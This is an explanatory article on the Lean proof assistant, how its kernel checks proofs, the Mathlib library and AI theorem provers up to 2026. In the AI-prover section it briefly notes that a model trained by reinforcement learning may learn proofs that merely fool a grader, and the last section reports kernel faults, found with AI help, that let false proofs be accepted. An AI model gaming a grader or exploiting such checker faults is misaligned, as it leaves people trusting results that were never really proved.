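# The Lean proof assistant and its use by AI theorem provers

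## How Lean checks proofs, and how mathematicians took it up, 2013–2023

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. People write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks the proofs. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), now develops it. Mathematicians have used Lean to build a large shared library, Mathlib, and since 2020 AI laboratories have made it the usual language for their systems' computer-checkable proofs.

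Lean checks formal proofs, which spell out every step so that a program can test it against fixed rules of logic. A person could in theory do this by hand, as the mathematician Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but there are so many steps that it is a job for software. Even with software, the work used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. That project used older proof assistants. Lean is now the most popular one among mathematicians.

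### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 3 has the type `Nat` (the natural numbers), and the function that doubles a number has the type `Nat → Nat`. A mathematical statement such as 2 + 2 = 4 is itself a type, and the objects of that type, called terms, are its proofs. Proving a statement means constructing a term of that type, which is impossible for a false statement because its type has no terms.

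The lecture notes *Notes on Lean* describe how logic corresponds to types. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of p and a proof of q. A proof that a claim holds for every number n is a function that takes n and returns a proof of the claim for that n. In this last case, the type of the output depends on the input, which is why Lean's logic is called dependent type theory.

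Lean checks a proof by type checking, which ordinary compilers do routinely. It determines whether a term has the type its author claims, which takes no mathematical judgment.

Almost everyone builds long proof terms with tactics rather than by hand. Tactics are commands such as "use induction on n" or "rewrite with this equation", and each one builds part of the term. According to the *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter of the Lean Language Reference, Lean parses the text, then a component called the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the user left implicit, producing a fully explicit proof term. The kernel, a C++ program, then checks that term. It can stay small because it doesn't run tactics or fill in missing pieces.

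The tactics therefore don't have to be correct for the check to be reliable. A tactic can run to thousands of lines, contain bugs or call an outside solver, and the kernel will still reject any bad term it produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that an arbitrarily complex program can prove a proposition without adding to the code that users must trust, because the program has to deliver its proof in the kernel's own language. This guarantee holds in full only for proofs that someone exports and rechecks separately. A user who just runs Lean also relies on its parser and elaborator, and everybody relies on the hardware. But the kernel checks a term the same way whatever its origin, so it works as well on the output of an AI system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as on a mathematician's.

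Mathematicians used to set theory sometimes wonder whether a theorem in Lean's unfamiliar logic is the same theorem they know. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to encode standard set theory in a type theory like Lean's. Werner also showed how to encode a dialect of that type theory in set theory with some very large infinite cardinals added.

### One proof, from tactic to kernel

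Lean builds the natural numbers from two constructors. Zero is a number, and if n is a number then so is its successor, `succ n`, which is n + 1. The definition of addition works by recursion on the second argument and has two clauses:

- n + 0 = n
- n + succ m = succ (n + m)

Now take two facts that look like twins, n + 0 = n and 0 + n = n. The Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean*, a textbook chapter, proves both, and in Lean they behave quite differently:

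```lean
theorem n_add_zero (n : Nat) : n + 0 = n := rfl

theorem zero_add_n (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [Nat.add_succ, ih]
```

The proof of the first theorem is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which works because both sides compute to the same expression. The first clause of the definition turns n + 0 into n, so the proof needs no further steps.

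Lean cannot reduce 0 + n to n by computation alone, because the definition of addition depends on whether the second argument is zero or a successor, and the variable n could be either. So the proof goes by induction. In the zero case the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which `rfl` proves. In the successor case the induction tactic supplies the hypothesis `ih`, that 0 + k = k, and the goal is 0 + succ k = succ k. The `rw` (rewrite) tactic uses the second clause of addition to turn the left side into succ (0 + k), then uses `ih` to turn that into succ k, which matches the right side.

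The kernel receives none of these commands. It receives a term built around `Nat.rec`, the recursor for the natural numbers. Lean generates a recursor whenever a user defines a type from constructors, and Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Inductive Types* chapter explains that induction is a special case of what recursors do. This one takes a property P, a proof of P(0), a function that turns any proof of P(k) into a proof of P(k + 1), and a number n. It returns a proof of P(n). A tidied version of the term for 0 + n = n is:

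```lean
Nat.rec (motive := fun k => 0 + k = k)
  rfl
  (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
  n
```

The "motive" is the property P. The second line proves P(0). The third line is the induction step, where `congrArg Nat.succ ih` applies "successor" to both sides of 0 + k = k to give succ (0 + k) = succ k. The step requires 0 + succ k = succ k, and the kernel uses the second clause of addition to compute that the two statements are the same. Each part has the type that `Nat.rec` requires, so the whole term has type 0 + n = n, and Lean records a theorem. If a faulty tactic had produced a term of type 0 + n = n + 1, the kernel would have rejected it because its type would not match the theorem's statement.

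Circular arguments fail for a related reason. If someone tries to prove the case k + 1 by citing the theorem for k + 1, Lean reports an error. The kernel's language allows recursion only through recursors, and a circular proof cannot be translated into them.

The term that `rw` actually produces is longer than this one. *Introduction to Lean*, a 2026 lecture, examines such a term, which contains helper functions and the names of the lemmas the proof used. A proof that cites a lemma refers to it by name instead of copying its proof, and without that sharing a library of several hundred thousand theorems would be unmanageable.

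### Axioms and "sorry"

Lean accepts some statements, called axioms, without proof. The Lean FRO's *Axioms* chapter lists the three used in ordinary mathematics. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. `Classical.choice` picks an element out of any non-empty type. Users may declare further axioms, but Lean cannot check whether these are consistent with the rest. A false axiom can let a user prove that 2 = 5.

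The placeholder `sorry` works through the same mechanism. It stands for a missing proof, and Lean turns it into an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement. A mathematician can therefore lay out a long argument as a chain of lemmas, put `sorry` under each, and compile the file before anyone fills the gaps. But a theorem can look finished when it is not, because Lean's editor puts a double check mark beside a theorem whose own proof is complete even if a lemma it cites still contains `sorry`.

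The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter advises users to run it and look for anything beyond the three standard axioms. If the list includes `sorryAx`, the result is unproved. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that the proof used compiled code for some calculation, so the reader has to trust the whole compiler as well as the kernel.

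Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem, because no command can settle whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The same chapter separates that question from whether the proof is valid. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends stricter tests for both than for an honest colleague's work.

### From Z3 to Lean 4

De Moura came to Lean from automated theorem proving. At Microsoft he had built Z3, a solver that works out without human help whether a set of logical constraints can all be satisfied. Z3 caught thousands of software defects. According to slides that the Lean FRO showed in June 2026, it was too brittle for proving whole programs correct, because a minor edit to the code could break its proof. Interactive proof assistants produced sturdy proofs but required a great deal of manual work. *The Lean Theorem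 Prover (System Description)*, the 2015 paper by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, gives Lean's aim as bridging the gap between the automated and interactive approaches.

The first release, Lean 0.1, came out in June 2014. Lean 2 followed in 2015 and had perhaps thirty users, de Moura told Gigante (2026) in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*. Mathematicians adopted Lean 3, released in January 2017, which let them write new tactics in Lean itself. De Moura was then working more or less alone at Microsoft, and he describes this openness partly as a trick for getting by without staff, since users who could change the system would build what they needed.

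Lean 3 was still a C++ program underneath, though, and users could extend only the parts its developers had opened up. In 2018 de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich, then a graduate student in Karlsruhe, started again. They wanted to make Lean a general-purpose language good enough to write Lean itself in, so that users could extend most of the system and development would go faster. De Moura says people thought he was crazy. By the end of 2020 the new system could compile itself, and Lean 4 was officially released on 8 September 2023. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*, about 90% of Lean's code is written in Lean. The official kernel is still in C++.

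By then the project had outgrown a research group, and in July 2023 de Moura and Ullrich founded the Lean FRO under Convergent Research, an incubator for non-profits of this kind. The money came from Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the Simons gift was $5 million, and the plan is for the organisation to run for five years and then become a permanent foundation like those behind Linux and Rust. Later donors include Alex Gerko, who in 2025 gave $5 million to the FRO and another $5 million to a new initiative for Mathlib, according to the Lean FRO's *About* page.

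### One library

In 2017 Mario Carneiro, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library and started Mathlib, a separate library for mathematics. By October 2026 it held nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code, by Hales's count. Over 700 people had contributed to it.

That Mathlib is a single library matters more than its size. If two projects each write their own definition of a group, a theorem from the first cannot be used in the second until somebody proves that the definitions agree, and the same goes for every notion built on groups. Mathlib has one definition, and anyone who needs a standard result such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it by name, so each addition makes the next one easier.

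One drawback of this arrangement is that a change near the bottom of the library can require changes in the files that depend on it. *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment*, a maintainer's talk, records one such change that touched 117 files, added 1,010 lines, removed 671 and took a lot of discussion beforehand. Mathlib had 25 maintainers then, and the talk raises the question of whether so few people could keep maintaining the library. Automatic tools called linters check that contributions follow the library's conventions, and people do the rest of the reviewing. Because the kernel checks whether a proof is valid, reviewers can concentrate on whether a definition is the right one and whether a result is general enough to be useful to others. Lean Pool, a newer collection, accepts work based on linters and a language model's judgment so that it can grow faster,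 in contrast to what it calls Mathlib's "high-bar human review".

Lean 4 could not run Lean 3 code, which put the single library, Mathlib, at risk. When work on Lean 4 began, Mathlib had about 40,000 lines, and rewriting it from scratch seemed tolerable as a worst case. By the time Lean 4 was ready, Mathlib had more than a million. Sceptics expected the change to split Lean's users for years, as the move from Python 2 to Python 3 had split Python's. Volunteers instead ported the entire library, finishing in July 2023.

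### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

A challenge from Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician at the University of Bonn, persuaded many outsiders that Lean could handle current research. On 5 December 2020, Scholze asked in *Liquid tensor experiment* for a formalization of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He explained that it was perhaps his most important theorem to date and that he was not quite sure it was true.

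The theorem belongs to condensed mathematics, a programme to replace topological spaces, the usual setting for studying continuity and limits, with objects that work better in algebra. For example, the real numbers can be given their usual topology or the "discrete" topology, in which no point is near any other. The map from the discrete version to the usual one that sends each number to itself matches the elements perfectly. In algebra, this would normally make it an equivalence, but the two spaces are different. Condensed sets fix this problem by describing a space through the maps into it from certain dust-like sets, called profinite sets. One profinite set consists of all infinite decimal expansions that start with "0.", and gluing together pairs like 0.0999… and 0.1000… produces the interval from 0 to 1.

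For the new foundations to serve in real analysis, Scholze and Clausen needed a good notion of a complete vector space over the real numbers. Their answer, "liquid" vector spaces, rests on this theorem. Let 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, let S be a profinite set, let M be the space of p′-measures on S (a variant of the usual measures), and let V be a p-Banach space, a complete space in which multiplying a vector by a number a multiplies its length by |a|ᵖ. Then

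Extⁱ(M, V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1.

The first of these Ext groups classifies the ways to combine M and V into a larger object other than setting them side by side, and the higher groups measure subtler versions of the same thing. If all these groups vanish, liquid vector spaces form a well-behaved algebraic category, and much of functional analysis can be done as algebra.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021), Scholze had worked out the hard part in one week of July 2019, almost entirely in his head. He suspected that nobody else had dared to go through the details. Study groups around the world had read the theory but stopped short of this proof. Others would use the theorem without examining its proof, so a mistake might survive for a long time. He also knew that he could be persuasive when wrong, because his full proof of another conjecture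 had once satisfied some top mathematicians before a fatal error came to light.

Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher in Freiburg, led the work. He had asked for the public statement, worried that he might spend two years on the project only to hear that everyone had believed Scholze anyway. The team soon saw that the work had two parts. The first was Theorem 9.4 in Scholze's lecture notes, a very technical result about estimates with explicit constants. The second was deriving the theorem about Ext from it. For the first part, they wrote a blueprint, a detailed version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language, broken into small lemmas and linked to the Lean code. Commelin posted pieces on the community's chat server, and people chose the ones that suited them. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student in Cambridge, spent a week on a single lemma close to his own field. Contributors did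 not have to understand the whole proof, and Scholze was available to answer questions.

They finished Theorem 9.4 on the night of 28 to 29 May 2021, and accounts of the experiment often stop there. They finished the second half on 14 July 2022, according to the project's repository, the Lean community's *lean liquid*, and the announcement by Commelin (2022), in *blogpost*. The Lean FRO's timeline lists the whole project as complete in July 2021, but the project's records contradict this. The community celebrated a "first milestone" in June 2021, and a later progress report, the Lean community's *Liquid Tensor Experiment* update, shows the main theorem with a `sorry` still to remove. In the summer of 2021, Quanta reported that Lean had found Scholze's work "100% correct". This was true of the part he had doubted most, but the theorem in his challenge was not fully checked until a year later.

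The second half took longer because much of the standard machinery did not yet exist in Lean. The team had to define Ext groups in general, then prove that condensed abelian groups have the properties that make the definition work. Scholze's proof also used a construction whose existence depends on homotopy theory that nobody had formalized. The team found a simpler substitute and justified it with a lemma they had not seen in the literature. The finished project was 90,967 lines long.

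Besides confirming the proof, the formalization revealed an oversight in the constants. Ullrich (2024), in *Lean*, quotes Scholze calling it "precisely the kind of oversight" he had feared. The corrections were minor, but the proof leaves so little slack that a larger discrepancy might have invalidated it. The team also simplified the argument. Scholze told Quanta that the experience had drastically changed his view of what proof assistants can do, and that he now saw no obstacle in principle to formalizing anything in Lean.

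The team still had to convince readers that it had proved the theorem Scholze meant. If it had defined Ext to be zero, for example, the result would have been trivial. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes how the team addressed this with a folder of small checked facts about each ingredient in the statement, intended for mathematicians who know little or no Lean. For the real numbers, the folder contains proofs that they form an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound, and that any other such field is isomorphic to them.

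## How AI theorem provers came to use Lean, 2020–2025

Lean's kernel checks all proofs the same way, however they were written, so a program can write them largely by guesswork, and a wrong guess wastes only the time Lean takes to reject it. In AI theorem provers, a language model guesses proofs, Lean checks them, and the model learns from those that pass.

### The propose-and-check loop

Take the theorem 0 + n = n again. A prover that works tactic by tactic starts from the statement with its proof missing and proceeds like this:

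1. The model reads the goal, `0 + n = n`, and proposes several tactics, say `rfl` and `induction n`.
2. Lean runs each one. It answers `rfl` with an error message and turns `induction n` into two new goals, the zero case and the successor case.
3. The model proposes tactics for the new goals, and so on until no goals remain or the time runs out.
4. The program stores the finished proof. Developers retrain the model on the stored proofs, and the improved model goes back to the problems it could not solve before.

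Other provers write a whole proof before sending it to Lean. According to *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), any large language model can do this without adaptation, but it has to infer what the goal looks like after each tactic. A step-by-step prover gets that information from Lean.

The loop suits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts and needs an efficient, accurate way to identify them. An expert or a second model has to grade a proof written in English, and the model in training may learn to write proofs that merely fool the grader. Lean's check takes some computing time but is much harder to fool. In practice, checking isn't quite automatic. Kripner and Straka found that the tool connecting their prover to Lean sometimes accepted invalid proofs, so they exported every proof and checked it again separately.

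A model learns nothing from a yes-or-no reward when it always fails, and little when it always succeeds. Developers therefore focus training on problems that the model solves only some of the time. NanoProof, for instance, samples a theorem less often after the prover has proved it several times in a row or has made many attempts and failed them all.

The main obstacle was the shortage of formal text. Language models learn ordinary mathematics from an enormous number of books, papers and web pages, but even today Mathlib has only a few hundred thousand proofs. The loop can produce more proofs only if it has statements to prove, and people had written few of those in Lean.

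### From Metamath to Lean

The first neural provers to build proofs step by step used Metamath, an older proof assistant, rather than Lean. Each step of a Metamath proof cites an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions into it. Kripner and Straka trace the step-by-step approach to Holophrasm, which searched for Metamath proofs. In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI built GPT-f, also for Metamath, around a GPT-style language model. They retrained the model on the proofs it found, a procedure now called expert iteration.

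AI theorem provers began using Lean by training on Mathlib. The LeanStep dataset paired the tactics in Mathlib's proofs with the goals they acted on, so that a model could learn which tactic a mathematician had chosen for a given goal. Polu and other OpenAI researchers then applied expert iteration to Lean.

To compare provers across systems, Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Polu published miniF2F, a set of 488 problems from olympiads, other school competitions and undergraduate courses. They planned versions for Lean, Metamath, Isabelle and HOL Light. Half of the problems are for development and the other 244 are for testing. In 2022 Meta's HyperTree Proof Search, which still worked in both Metamath and Lean, proved 41% of the test problems. When an induction produced two goals, the system treated them as separate problems and could divide its effort between them.

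LeanDojo, an open-source toolkit released in 2023, extracted training data from any Lean project, including which earlier lemmas each tactic had used. The lemma data mattered because a model cannot reliably reproduce the names of hundreds of thousands of theorems from its training. LeanDojo's own prover, ReProver, searches Mathlib for relevant lemmas and takes them as input before it proposes a tactic (*LAMP*, 2026).

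### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind dealt with the shortage of Lean statements by having a model translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Gemini, the company's language model, for this task and applied it to about one million problems. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the size of the resulting training set as 80 million, which would mean dozens of Lean versions of each original problem.

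Some of these translations will have been wrong. Such errors do limited harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise Lean statement and a proof of it is still correct. AlphaProof also tried to disprove statements, so even false ones gave it practice.

AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that taught itself chess and Go. Kripner and Straka, whose prover uses the same method on a small scale, describe the search in detail. The model suggests tactics for a goal and estimates how much work the goal still needs. Starting from the theorem, the search program builds a tree of goals. It repeatedly picks a promising goal, tries the suggested tactics, discards those that Lean rejects, and passes the estimates for the new goals back up the tree to guide which goal it picks next. Proving a goal takes only one successful tactic, but if that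 tactic leaves two new goals, both must be proved.

In NanoProof's version, a finished proof receives a reward of −d, where d is the depth of its tree. The model therefore learns to prefer short proofs and to split a problem into independent parts. NanoProof proved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems, given 16 attempts at each, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power.

AlphaProof trained for weeks before the July 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and kept training during the contest. When it could not solve a contest problem, it generated variations of it, tried to prove them, and learned from the proofs it found until it could solve the original.

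Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the solutions under the contest's rules.

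The systems achieved their silver-medal result under different conditions from the students. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, presumably because a mistranslation that is harmless in training would have invalidated a solution in the contest. The students had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others.

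### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

DeepMind kept AlphaProof's code and data private, while the Chinese company DeepSeek released its provers openly. The first DeepSeek-Prover, in 2024, was trained on a large set of synthetic proofs, and version 1.5 added reinforcement learning from Lean's feedback. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes the third prover in the series.

They began from a mismatch. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, could plan a proof but struggled to write a complete one in Lean. So they asked it only for the plan: some reasoning in ordinary language, then a Lean file that breaks the theorem into subgoals and puts `sorry` in place of each proof. A toy example of such a file looks like this:

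```lean
theorem two_mul_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h1 : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sorry
  have h2 : (a - b) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 2 * a * b + b ^ 2 := sorry
  linarith
```

If this compiles, the theorem follows from `h1` and `h2`, and only the subgoals remain to be proved. A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to prove each subgoal as a separate theorem and could use the earlier subgoals as assumptions. Here it might fill the first gap with `sq_nonneg (a - b)`, a Mathlib lemma about squares, and the second with `by ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities. Replacing the `sorry`s with these proofs gives a complete proof of the original theorem.

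Ren and colleagues built training examples from problems that the small prover could not solve whole but whose subgoals it had all solved. They combined the subgoal proofs into a full proof and attached it to the reasoning that DeepSeek-V3 had written when planning it. This produced only hundreds of examples, but each one led from informal reasoning to a proof that Lean accepts. They trained a 671-billion-parameter model on these examples and a larger set of plain Lean proofs from expert iteration. They also used the subgoals as training problems, which helped because the model solved them more often than the original problems.

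The last stage of training was reinforcement learning. In each round the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 problems and received a reward of 1 for every proof that Lean accepted and 0 for the rest. Its proofs often strayed from its plan, so early in this stage the researchers also penalised it for leaving out planned lemmas. The penalty improved its accuracy, especially on theorems that needed many steps.

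DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 88.9% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts at each, and 61.9% with a single attempt. In 2024, *PutnamBench* introduced a harder benchmark of the same name, drawn from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. No method tested in the paper solved more than 1% of it. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658 problems, or about 7%.

### From specialist provers to general-purpose models

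Later systems soon beat those scores. By the end of 2025, Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, had reached 99.6% on miniF2F, and its successor had solved most of the problems in PutnamBench.

ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) argues that earlier provers called Lean either too often, after every tactic, or too rarely, after a whole proof. The new model works lemma by lemma. It can search Mathlib, run small Python programs and submit lemmas to Lean, and it saves proven lemmas for later use. To plan a proof, a second model writes it in ordinary language and a third turns that into a Lean file of lemmas marked with `sorry`, much as DeepSeek-V3 did. The system revises the plan if the prover disproves a lemma, and breaks a lemma down further if the prover can neither prove nor disprove it.

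Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems, 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours, and 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO. It solved only 33 of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams, partly because Mathlib did not yet cover enough of the background.

The American start-up Harmonic built a similar system called Aristotle. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes it as a combination of a fine-tuned model that searches for Lean proofs, a tree search, and a component that reasons informally. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems.

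In 2026 general-purpose models overtook most of the Lean specialists. In June, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) published *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, which tested 14 models on 50 problems from miniF2F and 50 from miniCTX, a benchmark whose problems depend on definitions and lemmas introduced just before them. The best general-purpose models did well on both sets. The specialists did reasonably well on miniF2F but came last on miniCTX by a wide margin, which suggests that they had adapted too closely to self-contained competition problems, one likely reason they were overtaken. However, the samples were small, and a faulty setting may have held back one family of specialists.

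By autumn these models needed little more than good access to Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gave them a file to edit, Lean's error messages and a search tool for Mathlib, and ran them until a separate program accepted the proof or the budget ran out. This is the propose-and-check loop without the final retraining step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 problems this way, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO.

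| Prover | Published | PutnamBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Methods tested by the benchmark's makers | 2024 | at most 1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 2025 | 49 of 658 |
| AlphaProof | 2025 | 56.1% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 580 of 660 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 of 672 |
| GPT-5.5 with h1 | October 2026 | 670 of 672 |

The provers in this table used very different amounts of resources. AlphaProof used about 500 days of a Google AI chip's time per problem, according to *Seed-Prover 1.5*. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that its system cost an average of $74 per problem and a maximum of $1,469. Aleph also found 28 problems whose Lean statement did not match the English original, which means some earlier provers had lost marks on faulty problems. The benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

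Several systems now score 100% on PutnamBench, so it can no longer rank the best provers. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a private set of 100 advanced undergraduate and graduate problems, has nearly reached the same limit. As of 29 October 2026, three of Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models had solved all 100, for $0.56 to $2.70 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had solved 99, and Aristotle 86. Lean's developers have started a harder benchmark, lean-eval, and intended most of it to be too hard for public models at launch. By November, Axiom Prover, a specialist system, led the benchmark's public leaderboard with 264 problems solved.

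### Why Lean rather than another proof assistant

Much of this work could have been done in other proof assistants. GPT-f used Metamath, and Baldur, which pioneered whole-proof generation, used Isabelle. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the earlier system from which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 took the idea of planning in ordinary language first, also used Isabelle. But when SIGPLAN, the programming-languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave Lean its 2025 software award, it called Lean "the de facto choice for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning".

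De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* includes the award citation and makes the case for Lean. He is an interested party, and some of his reasons are stronger than others.

Mathlib is a stronger reason to use Lean for advanced mathematics than for competition problems, because a prover needs many definitions and lemmas before it can even state an advanced problem. *PutnamBench*, a set of competition problems, has 672 problems in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq (then called Coq), so a laboratory could have competed in Isabelle on almost equal terms.

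De Moura also stresses that Lean shows the current goal, the available hypotheses and what has changed after each tactic, whereas a push-button solver reports only success or failure, which gives a model nothing to learn from. This gives Lean an advantage over solvers such as his own Z3, but Isabelle and Rocq also show the remaining goals as a proof proceeds. Metamath is at a disadvantage here because it has no tactics, so a prover must spell out every small step.

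Lean also uses a single language for programs, proofs and new tactics. Kripner and Straka relied on this when they built their tool for turning Mathlib's proofs into training data. Developers who extend Rocq or Isabelle usually have to work in a second language, OCaml for Rocq and Standard ML for Isabelle.

Lean's community may have mattered more than any technical feature. In its AlphaProof announcement, DeepMind thanked the contributors to Lean and Mathlib, without whom it said AlphaProof "wouldn't have been possible", and listed Bhavik Mehta from the Liquid Tensor Experiment among its Lean experts. Each new prover also left behind datasets, benchmarks and tools that made Lean the easier choice for the next one.

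Josef Urban, a researcher in automated reasoning in Prague, thinks the choice of proof assistant matters much less now. In January 2026 he reported that commercial language models had written about 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks in Megalodon, a proof assistant that hardly anyone uses. He concluded that autoformalization can work in any proof assistant. If models can write the library they need, Mathlib's head start matters less, although people still have to check that the new definitions are correct.

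### Did every olympiad medal depend on Lean?

Some major AI systems achieved medal-level results at the IMO without Lean, contrary to de Moura's stronger claim in the same essay that all of them used it. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal, by writing proofs in ordinary language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think did the same and that its gold-medal score was official. Even the Lean-based systems from DeepMind and ByteDance used other software for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2 and Seed-Geometry respectively.

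AlphaProof, Aristotle and Seed-Prover all wrote their formal proofs in Lean, and no medal-level system is known to have used Isabelle, Rocq or Metamath.

The 2025 results raised the question of whether formal proof was worth the effort for AI. *Seed-Prover 1.5* points out that a DeepSeek model writing in ordinary language had scored almost perfectly on the 2024 Putnam competition, while AlphaProof, using a great deal of computation, had solved only 56% of a benchmark that was easier on average. ByteDance's researchers still favoured Lean, because a model can practise in it on a large scale and always have its proofs checked accurately. Proofs in ordinary language also needed people to check them, and human graders had to read OpenAI's and Google's gold-medal proofs to establish that they were correct.

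## AI-written research proofs and faults in the proof checker, 2026

In 2026 AI systems moved from competition problems with known solutions to open research questions and formalizations millions of lines long. Nobody reads a proof of that length line by line, so confidence in it depends on the program that checks it. That summer, people working with AI models found faults in Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, that let it accept proofs of false statements.

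### From competition problems to research

Google DeepMind published its work on AlphaProof Nexus in May. The system tried 353 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, according to Luhui Dev's *DeepMind AlphaProof Nexus Explained*. A success rate under 3% would be poor on PutnamBench, but each solution here was a new theorem.

The basic version described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) runs several independent agents, each of which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to edit a proof sketch. Lean compiles the sketch after every turn, and the agent uses any error message to guide its next edit. Markers in the file enclose expressions, such as parameters, whose values the agent may change. The agent succeeds when it proves the target theorem with no `sorry` left.

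Autoformalization advanced quickly too. Hales recalls that in September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with a system that needed human guidance whenever it got stuck. In March 2026 the company announced an autoformalization of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. It was initially about 500,000 lines long, as long as the Kepler proof that had taken 20 work-years, and was later edited down to about 200,000.

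Anthropic went much further with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A team of Claude agents formalized a version of Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof between 7 and 17 August, and the company announced the result on 4 September. The agents worked on a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a plain-language description of each intermediate theorem so that they could find and reuse one another's work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the model's output at about six billion tokens (words or parts of words).

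The new proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's technical report. About 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate, and the code is not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib. The proof covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formalization by other mathematicians covers the smaller odd primes.

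Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize part of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In his blog post Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's work taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, since he was already 99.9% sure of the proof. He was impressed that AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of literature in 11 days. He expects them to start on new research soon, and to expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" that nobody has written down. His own project continues because he also promised to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers.

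OpenAI released ten results in August and 722 manuscripts in October. In a later Xena post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. People who wanted to check the proof used con-leche, a new checker that had its own proof of correctness. Lean's developers had created con-leche because of what happened in July.

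### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The first of that summer's faults got little attention. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. To exploit it, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram. Metaprograms, including harmless ones such as tactics, are programs that run inside Lean while it processes a file. According to Lean's release notes (2026), a malicious metaprogram running alongside the kernel already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

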